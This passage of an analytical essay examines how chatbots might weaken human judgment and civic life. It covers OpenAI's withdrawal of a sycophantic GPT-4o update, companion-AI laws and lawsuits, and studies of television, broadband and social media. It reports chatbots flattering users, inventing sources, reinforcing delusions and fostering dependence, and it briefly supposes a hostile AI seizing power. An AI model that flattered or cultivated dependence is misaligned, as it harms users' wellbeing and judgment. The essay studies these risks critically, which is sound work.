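Training might help people distrust chatbots at the right moments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes applying inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. McGuire found that people who had practised answering a weak version of an argument were better at resisting a stronger one later. Similarly, students could let a chatbot flatter them or invent a source, discover what it had done, and learn to recognise the pattern. Komissarov argues that this works better than telling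 students that chatbots make mistakes, because knowing about a bias rarely stops people from having it.

Inoculation has worked against misinformation. Komissarov describes an experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) that showed about 5.4 million people 90-second YouTube ads on manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating. Viewers became better at spotting these techniques. Each view cost about five cents, so reaching 100 million people at that price would cost about $5 million.

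Nobody has shown that the method works for chatbots. Komissarov's evidence is informal observation of his own students, who at first accepted AI answers uncritically, then became frustrated, and finally learned to check the answers that mattered. They had chosen to take a course on AI, so they may have been more willing to learn than most users. Understanding how a chatbot works also doesn't necessarily prevent emotional attachment to it, and Komissarov acknowledges that his course deals less well with attachment than with false information.

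Training could also teach people to use AI better without relying on it less, which might be the best outcome for many of them. For example, someone who lets a chatbot translate a menu but checks its advice on medication still controls the decisions that matter.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Companies can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once, which makes this potentially the fastest way to stop the effects from growing. The best-documented example is OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about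 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and the whole episode lasted less than a week.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its tests measured it. Its expert testers noticed a change in tone but did not identify it as flattery. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance and explained little in its release notes.

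Afterwards, the company began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block its release, even if trial users liked it. This could make a lasting difference because it lets experts reject a model that users like. But the company decides how to apply the rule, and it loses money if it rejects such a model.

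GPT-4o, the model behind the update, was much harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Some had become attached to it, while others, according to OpenAI (2026), wanted more time to move their work to other models. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that may have meant hundreds of thousands of people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026).

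These protests suggest that we can't rely on reactance to protect people's independence, because it can just as easily lead them to defend their dependence on AI. The users felt that OpenAI was taking away a freedom and fought to get it back, but that freedom was access to the chatbot.

The company also had commercial reasons to keep the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that GPT-4o helped produce big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Lawsuits may have added to the pressure to retire the model. A California judge had just decided to combine 13 cases against the company over users who had died by suicide, attempted it or suffered mental breakdowns, and over at least one killing.

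Later models flatter people less. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the company's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. Transluce, an outside nonprofit laboratory, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

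OpenAI changed ChatGPT again on 29 October 2026 to shorten its answers and reduce excessive praise. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the change mainly affected users of the free version and the cheaper Go subscription. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. That month, OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the tone could adapt to each person's preferences. This respects people's choices, but someone who prefers flattery may still get it.

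These corrections make personal effects less likely to simply grow with the number of users. But they mostly concern flattery and mental health crises, which attract complaints and lawsuits. A chatbot that gives honest, accurate and friendly answers could still lead people to stop practising a skill. Few users would complain about that, and companies may not see it as a fault.

### Laws and courts

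Laws can require companies to make changes that their customers haven't asked for. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires companies to remind users, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a person. California requires companies to give similar reminders to users known to be minors and suggest they take a break, and it lets people sue if a violation harms them.

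These rules may save lives, but they do little about ordinary dependence or deference. Even the heaviest users in the trial by MIT and OpenAI spent less than half an hour a day with ChatGPT, so a reminder after three hours would rarely reach them. Most adults already know that a chatbot isn't human, and telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce the effect of flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

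Courts can examine the product's design more directly. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. Tom's Guide reports that she accuses the company of hiding features that make ChatGPT flattering so that people, including children, stay on it as long as possible. If she wins, other companies may have a financial reason to reduce flattery before anyone sues them.

Lawsuits work best when a particular person has suffered a serious injury that a lawyer can trace to a product. Mild effects spread across millions of people could matter most for society, but they are much harder to bring to court. Someone who has become slightly worse at arguing with friends may never notice, let alone prove that a chatbot was responsible.

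### The data center votes

American voters showed in November 2026 that they could resist the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data center construction. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

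This supports Jedlička's objection that people will not simply watch AI spread. The opponents had to organise, get their proposals onto the ballot and persuade their neighbours, often against companies with far more money. Chatbots had not left these communities unable to act together.

But the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which affect people whether or not they use a chatbot. Residents can see a building site and read a bill, but they can't see whether staff at the local benefits office have stopped checking an AI's decisions. The votes show that people can resist visible harms, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a gradual loss of judgment. A town that rejects a data center can also keep using chatbots that run in another state.

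Local resistance may become harder once a town depends on the industry. If a data center pays for a third of a town's budget, residents who would have voted against building it might now vote to keep it, because closing it would mean laying off teachers. They would still have a vote, but the town's dependence on the data center would make them less willing to use it to close the center.

### Slow organisations

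AI can improve much faster than organisations change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will largely determine how soon this happens. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnoses has to connect it to patients' records, retrain its doctors and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Similarly, when factories adopted electricity, many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and took decades to redesign the factory around smaller ones.

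This gives people time to notice problems and is a reason to doubt that institutions will soon replace most of their staff. Kapoor and colleagues also see AI advancing fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify, with a widening gap between those and open-ended tasks. Much of the work of judges, teachers and ministers is open-ended, so institutions may need people for it longer than the displacement argument suggests.

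Deference can spread without any reorganisation. The intern who used ChatGPT on a judge's draft, for example, did not have to wait for the court to buy new software. People are also least likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes in open-ended work, because there is no answer to check against. The tasks safest from displacement may therefore be among those where people are most likely to defer to a chatbot.

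Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to correct its effects. In the simple model, if slow procedures halved both the rate at which officials picked up the habit and the rate at which they dropped it, the share of officials with the habit would still settle at 60 per cent, but would take twice as long to get there. The delay is useful only if somebody acts during it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

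### Responding as problems emerge

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson (2025) argues that people have more chances to correct a gradual problem than a sudden one. By the time a hostile AI or a small group using AI tries to seize power, it may be too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment would let people learn from its early stages and use AI to help find solutions. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

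Davidson also suggests how culture could correct itself. People would see those who let AI exploit their weaknesses lose money and status, and they and the next generation would copy those who did well by using AI in ways that helped them. This already happens with other habits, as when many people drink less after watching a relative ruin their life with alcohol.

Imitation could protect people only if they can see the harm and connect it to its cause. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured among users of a sycophantic chatbot was too small for any neighbour to notice. Deference can even look like success, because a consultant who accepts everything a chatbot writes may produce more reports and earn more than a careful colleague. Others then copy the consultant, and in the models of lost skill, this kind of imitation drives people into reliance. To be protected,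 people would have to copy those who were living well rather than those who were earning most.

Culture also affects what people admire. If the most popular films, songs and influencers made constant use of AI companions look glamorous, people might stop seeing a life without friends as something to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues add that cultural defences take time to develop. Most people have learned to ignore emails from strangers offering a fortune, but that trick stayed much the same for years, while chatbots change every few months.

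Davidson's larger disagreement is about who would lose influence. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, he sees no convincing reason why the owners would lose control of them. Workers and voters could lose their power, but a small number of company owners and government leaders would gain it. He thinks that everyone losing influence despite reliable AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals. Most people would be just as powerless whether a few people kept control or no one did.

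Duvenaud, one of the researchers behind the original argument, suggested in a separate online discussion that loyal AI advisers might not be enough to prevent a collective loss. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it. The diplomats might negotiate peace. They might also race to make threats they could not take back, or reject a power-sharing deal because it could weaken their own side later. Duvenaud is not certain which would happen. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent, and on how much the participants would have to give up to cooperate.

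Duvenaud also doubts that noticing a chatbot's faults will make people stop using it. He compares AI to Wikipedia, which many people consider biased on political subjects but still use because they have nothing better. A population could know that its main source of information was biased and still depend on it.

Davidson did not rank flattering AI among the most serious threats, because he reasoned that AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and this honesty might carry over to other subjects. He also tried to construct the best case against his own position. In that case, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and justifies their choices. Companies then stop offering AI that tells uncomfortable truths, because it makes them look bad. A minority might keep using honest systems, but others would treat the minority's warnings as personal attacks. Davidson found this story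 more convincing than he had expected, but it did not change his view.

The evidence so far partly supports both sides. OpenAI reduced flattery after public complaints and lawsuits, as Davidson would expect. But people in experiments preferred flattering chatbots without noticing the flattery, and thousands of users fought to keep GPT-4o, which resembles the start of the decline he imagines.

### Conditions for an effective brake

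A safeguard can stop a harmful effect from growing only if it detects the harm, acts faster than the harm grows, and doesn't depend on the abilities or relationships that people are losing.

Asking whether users are satisfied isn't a reliable way to detect these effects, because people may like what harms them. Somebody has to measure what is at risk, such as how well officials spot planted errors or how well students write without help. These measurements should begin before the effect is common, because once everyone in a profession uses AI, there may be nobody left to compare them with.

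The faster a harm grows, the sooner countermeasures have to take effect. In the simple model, with r at 0.5 and k at 0.2, deference at first grows by roughly a third each year. New York's law on AI companions took effect three years after ChatGPT's launch, and in that time a habit growing at this rate would become almost two and a half times as common. That may be acceptable if it starts with one official in 1,000, but not if it starts with one in five. Companies can act within days, but they often do so only after a scandal. Laws take years, but they can stay in force after the scandal has passed.

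The last condition rules out several obvious safeguards. A union can't threaten to strike if employers no longer need its members, and human reviewers are little use if they have forgotten how to do the work. Friends can't warn someone about relying too much on a chatbot once that person has stopped seeing them. Even training can fail this test if the teachers rely on the same chatbot to prepare the course and mark the answers.

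Airline pilots already have a safeguard that nearly meets all these conditions. In many countries they must pass a simulator test every six to twelve months, in which an examiner can turn off the autopilot and watch them fly by hand. The test reveals a loss of skill even if the pilot feels confident. It happens on a fixed schedule, whether or not there has been an accident, and it doesn't rely on the pilot's judgment. However, the examiners need to keep practising too, because the test depends on them.

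Other professions could adopt similar tests, at least for skills that are easy to examine. Weakened human ties would be much harder to detect this way, because no one can require yearly checks on people's friendships. A community may not discover that its members have drifted apart until it needs them to act together.

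## What television, broadband and social media did to civic life

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans in the late twentieth century stopped joining clubs and going to local meetings partly because they stayed at home to watch television. If he was right, a small change in how individuals spent their evenings weakened a whole country's ability to act together. The argument that chatbots could lead to a society-wide loss of human influence depends on a similar step from personal to collective effects.

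It is difficult to show that television reduced civic participation. People who dislike meetings may watch more television, and a village whose head never organises anything may have few clubs and many people who watch out of boredom. The most convincing studies therefore compare places where television reception depended on something unrelated to local social life, such as whether a mountain blocked the signal.

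### Television in Javanese villages

In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) studied about 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Television stations aimed their signals mainly at the big cities, and mountains blocked reception in some villages but not in others nearby. Olken compared villages in the same district, which were about equally far from the cities. Within districts, reception was largely unrelated to village characteristics in 1990, before private television arrived, such as the number of schools and mosques. The number of channels was therefore probably the main difference between villages with good reception and their neighbours.

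Each extra channel led people to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. Mountains block radio signals too, so the study can't separate the effects of television from those of radio.

| Outcome | Change with each extra television channel |
|---|---|
| Social groups in the village | 7% fewer |
| Attendance at group meetings, per adult | 11% lower |
| Groups that include a savings scheme | 14% fewer |
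| Share of people who say that people in general can be trusted | 4 percentage points lower (the average was 25%) |
| Attendance at meetings about the village road | 3% lower |
| Number of people who spoke at those meetings | No detectable change |
| Road money that engineers could not account for | No increase |

A typical village had 179 groups, including Koran study circles, school committees and neighbourhood associations. Most of the decline was in secular groups, while religious ones held up fairly well. People did not compensate by visiting friends and neighbours more often. Surveys from across Indonesia before and after private television arrived showed a similar pattern. Each extra channel lowered the chance that someone had taken part in any social organisation in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points.

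Olken could also test whether the villages were worse governed, because each was building a road with public money. Villagers planned the road at open meetings, where the people in charge also had to explain how they had spent the funds. Researchers attended the meetings and noted who came, who spoke and what they discussed. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the roads had cost. On average, villages claimed to have spent roughly a quarter more than the engineers' estimate.

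Villages with better reception had no more money missing than others, and may have had less. Villagers there were just as likely to raise a problem with corruption or take serious action, such as asking for an outside audit. Attendance had fallen mostly among officials and informal leaders, but enough people still came and spoke.

Attendance at the meetings may never have limited theft. In an earlier experiment in the same villages, Olken had found that getting more people to attend made no significant difference to how much money went missing. Television therefore weakened what many people assumed was a safeguard, though it did little to protect the road funds. The missing groups could still have mattered for things he didn't measure, such as whether villagers could unite against a bad village head.

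### Entertainment television in Italy

In Italy, a change in viewers did affect national politics. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) studies Mediaset, the television network that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s by buying up local stations. Its signal reached about half of Italians in 1985 and 98 per cent by the end of 1990. It broadcast soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows, with no news until 1991. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993, so helping him win elections was not the reason the network broadcast where it did in 1985.

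The researchers compared towns within the same small areas, using differences in reception caused by the terrain. A town's signal strength in 1985 was unrelated to how it voted from 1976 to 1992, but a signal one standard deviation stronger raised Forza Italia's vote share in 1994 by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in each of the next four elections, through 2008. It had disappeared by 2013, but that year towns with a stronger early signal gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo.

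These effects look small, but towns that Mediaset reached before 1985 had only about three more years of it during the 1980s than the others. Durante and colleagues estimate that without the entertainment television of that decade, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer seats in 1994, 61 fewer in 1996 and 40 fewer in 2001. To get these rough figures, they assume that each extra year of exposure has the same effect and that the lost votes would have gone to the coalition's main rival.

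The effect on voting came entirely from people who were under 10 or 55 or older in 1985, the two age groups that watched the most television. It was about 8 percentage points in the younger group and 10 in the older one, but the two groups seem to have changed for different reasons.

People exposed as young children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on a numeracy test in 2012 and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on a literacy test. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for numeracy runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. Television itself may not have been the cause, since Durante and colleagues cite research in which educational programmes seem to have improved children's abilities.

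Older viewers showed no measurable loss of interest in politics, but they had become attached to Mediaset, starting with its quiz shows. Once the network introduced news several years later, they were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from its channels. That news favoured Berlusconi, the network's owner, so their viewing habit gave him an audience for political messages.

Familiarity with Berlusconi, a higher opinion of him and gratitude to him all explain early viewers' votes poorly. More than 90 per cent of Italians already knew who he was in 1994, whether or not they had received his channels early. Early viewers did not have a clearly higher opinion of him. Gratitude would also be an odd reason to vote for the Five Star Movement, which was very critical of him.

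### Why the results differed

Small changes add up in an election in a way they don't at a village meeting. Every vote counts once, so if television moves one voter in a hundred towards a party, the party's share rises by about one point. At a meeting about a road, one person who notices that the gravel is missing may be enough to change the result, while ten people who would have sat in silence can stay at home without affecting it.

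The Italian effect also pushed voters in a common direction, and some politicians were in a position to benefit. Durante and colleagues analysed 38 television appearances by 15 politicians and found that Berlusconi consistently used simpler words than his rivals. In 2013, Grillo's language was simpler than that of every mainstream politician except Berlusconi. Berlusconi's and Grillo's parties both did best among less educated and less civically active voters, and early exposure seems to have increased the number of such voters. In Java, there is no sign that anyone was in a position to exploit the fall in attendance.

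Time may explain part of the difference. Italian children who watched Mediaset in 1985 began voting in 1994, and the researchers could follow their votes for almost twenty years. The Javanese data come from about ten years after private television arrived, when few of the children who had grown up with it were old enough to run a village.

The two studies also measured different things. Olken could not study turnout, because 99 per cent of the people in his survey said they had voted. Durante and colleagues did not test whether Italian towns became more corrupt. Javanese television may have changed how people voted, and Italian television may have left local government unharmed.

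Even in Italy, the public kept its influence over the state. Berlusconi's coalition narrowly lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, so voters could still change their government. Television changed what some of them wanted, or whom they found persuasive. That gave one broadcaster more influence than other citizens had, which is closer to a concentration of power than to a loss of influence by everyone.

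### Broadband, turnout and associations

Broadband took people's time as television had, but it also let them discuss politics and organise. In England, it seems to have reduced voting. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2017), in *Internet and Politics*, compared turnout in local elections between 2006 and 2010 across 7,707 wards, the small areas that elect local councillors. They used rainfall to isolate the effect of broadband. Rain damages telephone lines and makes reliable broadband more expensive to provide, so wetter places got less of it. Rainfall had no effect on turnout in local elections from 1996 to 2000, before broadband spread, which suggests that rain itself was not keeping voters at home.

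Turnout fell by about 0.25 percentage points for each one-point increase in the share of households with broadband. The decline was concentrated in wards with more young and less educated people. Broadband seems to have displaced local newspapers and radio, which carried more local news, and young and less educated people were the least likely to read news online instead.

The share of British households with broadband rose from 6 to 74 per cent between 2003 and 2011. The estimate of 0.25 comes from differences of about one point in broadband use, so it can't safely be applied to this 68-point rise, where it would imply a 17-point fall in turnout. Studies in Germany and Italy found smaller effects.

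Gavazza and colleagues also found that for each extra point of broadband, council spending was at least 0.26 per cent lower and local property taxes were at least 0.29 per cent lower. Spending on social housing and social services, which mostly helps less educated people, fell the most, while spending on education fell the least. If this result is right, people who stopped voting got less from their councils, and a change in individuals' media habits had reduced one group's influence. But the researchers call this evidence tentative because they had data on only 113 councils and could not rule out other explanations as well as they could for turnout.

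Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, studied broadband's effect on civic associations using the layout of Britain's telephone network. Engineers placed the exchanges in the 1930s, when a long copper wire did not affect the quality of a phone call. Seventy years later, the same wires carried broadband, which slows sharply with distance. Homes near an exchange therefore got fast internet and those further away often did not, for reasons unrelated to the people living in them.

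Geraci and colleagues followed British households from 1997 to 2017. Before broadband became common, living near a telephone exchange made no difference to changes in civic life. Afterwards, living 1.8 kilometres closer made people 4.7 per cent less likely to take part in civic organisations. The fall was 5.1 per cent for organisations such as political parties and 7.8 per cent for groups such as volunteering associations. They estimate that this affected about 450,000 people.

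Friendships did not suffer. A trial that measured only private relationships, as the chatbot trials did, would therefore have found broadband harmless.

The effects differed in other countries. Geraci and colleagues describe a study by Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) that found no significant effect of broadband on social ties in East Germany. They suggest that Germans were already more active in their communities than Britons and used the internet more for keeping in touch, while Britons used it more for shopping and entertainment. In Italy, Campante and colleagues (2018) found that broadband at first reduced political engagement, but that social media later encouraged new forms of it. In Russia, the social network VK helped people organise protests in 2011. A medium's early effect on civic life can therefore weaken or reverse as people find new uses for it.

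### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before an election

Researchers could study social media with a large randomised experiment instead of relying on differences in terrain and telephone wiring. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the American presidential election. They paid the others $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the groups differed for five weeks. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the study and had researchers on the team, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block the results.

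Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on people's overall political knowledge, perhaps because two changes partly cancelled out. People who left knew less about recent news, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They may also have become slightly better at recognising false stories, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Hostility towards the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations among people who left either platform, but this change was also not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues cite research that found this hostility grew by about 0.02 standard deviations a year from 1978. If the estimate is right, leaving for five weeks would have undone at most about a year and a half of that growth. People's opinions on political issues moved no closer together.

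Leaving either platform had no detectable effect on turnout, and the results rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. People who left took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump. His share of the two-party vote fell by an estimated one point or slightly more, but this effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. A shift of that size could decide a close election, so the experiment does not show that Facebook was politically unimportant.

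The participants in the experiment were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users who were shown an invitation, about 53,000 agreed to take part and were willing to leave. The experiment therefore missed people who would not leave Facebook at any price, and Facebook may affect those people more.

### What individual experiments miss

Fewer than 10,000 people in the experiment had to leave a platform for the full six weeks, while almost everyone they knew stayed. Their friends still repeated what they read there, newspapers reported on it, and politicians wrote speeches that would do well on it. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing many users at once could change how people get information and what the media cover.

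A simple equation shows the problem. Let *y* be how hostile someone is to the other party, compared with a country where the platform doesn't exist:

y = a × u + b × U

Here *u* is 1 if the person uses the platform and 0 if not, and *U* is the share of everyone else who uses it. The direct effect of the person's own use is *a*, and the effect of living among users is *b*. In an experiment, *U* is the same for both groups, so when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, the *b* term cancels and they measure only *a*. If everyone used the platform, its full effect would be *a* + *b*.

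If *a* were 0.03 standard deviations and *b* were 0.30, the platform would have made people much more hostile, but the experiment would find only *a*, about a tenth of the total effect. *b* could also be zero, or negative if users passed on useful information to others. A small result for individuals is therefore compatible with a large collective harm, a large collective benefit or neither.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that hid political ads from some users. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, these ads had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes in 2020. This experiment has the same limitation, because hiding ads from some users does not show how campaigns would have behaved if nobody could buy them.

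Studies of television and broadband capture more of the collective effect because whole places gained access together. When better reception kept one Javanese household at home watching television, its neighbours often had better reception too, so the savings group they shared might close. But these studies miss effects on the whole country. If Italian politicians everywhere simplified their language to suit television, towns with and without early access to Mediaset would have heard the same speeches, so comparing the towns would not reveal the change.

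### Trapped together

People can also keep using a product that most of them wish did not exist. Economists usually measure what an app is worth to someone by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can badly mislead when an app makes life worse for people who don't use it, for instance by leaving them out of their friends' conversations.

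Suppose, using made-up figures, that a student would be $5 better off if an app disappeared. If she alone left it, she would miss so much that she would be $50 worse off than in a world without the app. She would therefore want at least $45 to leave alone, but would pay up to $5 for everyone to leave together. A company could cite the $45 as proof that she values its product, although she would rather it had never existed.

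Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students, using real financial incentives. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram both made students better off, but they made students worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who were not on the platforms. Large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it not exist.

People can be caught in this kind of trap without having lost a skill or become emotionally dependent. A student may know what the app is doing to her and be able to live without it, but quitting on her own would still leave her worse off than staying. Telling her about the harm would not help much, while a school that got everyone to quit at once might. Allcott and colleagues offered to pay people to quit Facebook individually, so people's reluctance to accept is poor evidence that they were glad Facebook existed.

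Chatbots may create a weaker trap of this kind. People mostly talk to chatbots alone, so nobody misses a party because they don't use one. But a student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use a chatbot, even if the whole class would prefer to do without. Researchers could test this by asking students how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a term, first if they were the only one to do so and then if all their classmates did too.

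### How chatbots differ

Television and broadband seem to have weakened associations largely by taking up people's time, although in Java they also reduced trust. Chatbots can save organisers time instead, so the decline in Javanese savings groups is a poor guide to how chatbots will affect tenants' associations.

In other respects, chatbots could have a greater effect than television or broadband. Unlike television, they can respond when someone asks whether to leave their husband. Broadband didn't harm friendships in Britain, but a flattering chatbot slightly reduced users' satisfaction with their social lives in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. However, Mediaset broadcast the same programmes to everyone, while chatbots that adapt to each user could push people in different directions, which would make a shift like the one in Italy less likely.

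Television kept some Javanese villagers away from the road meetings, but those who came still had to judge the accounts themselves. If everyone who spoke at a meeting deferred to the same chatbot, the theft could go unnoticed even at a full meeting. Earlier media also couldn't do the work of an institution's staff, such as an army's soldiers, so their history provides almost no evidence about the displacement route.

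Researchers also had decades to observe the effects of earlier media. Mediaset's influence on children became visible only when they grew up, and by then the network was part of ordinary life. Similar comparisons may be harder to make for chatbots, because anyone with an internet connection can use one, regardless of local terrain. Researchers could still compare schools or workplaces that introduced chatbots at different times, but some results will take years to appear. For example, a child who was nine when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 won't turn 18 until about 2031.
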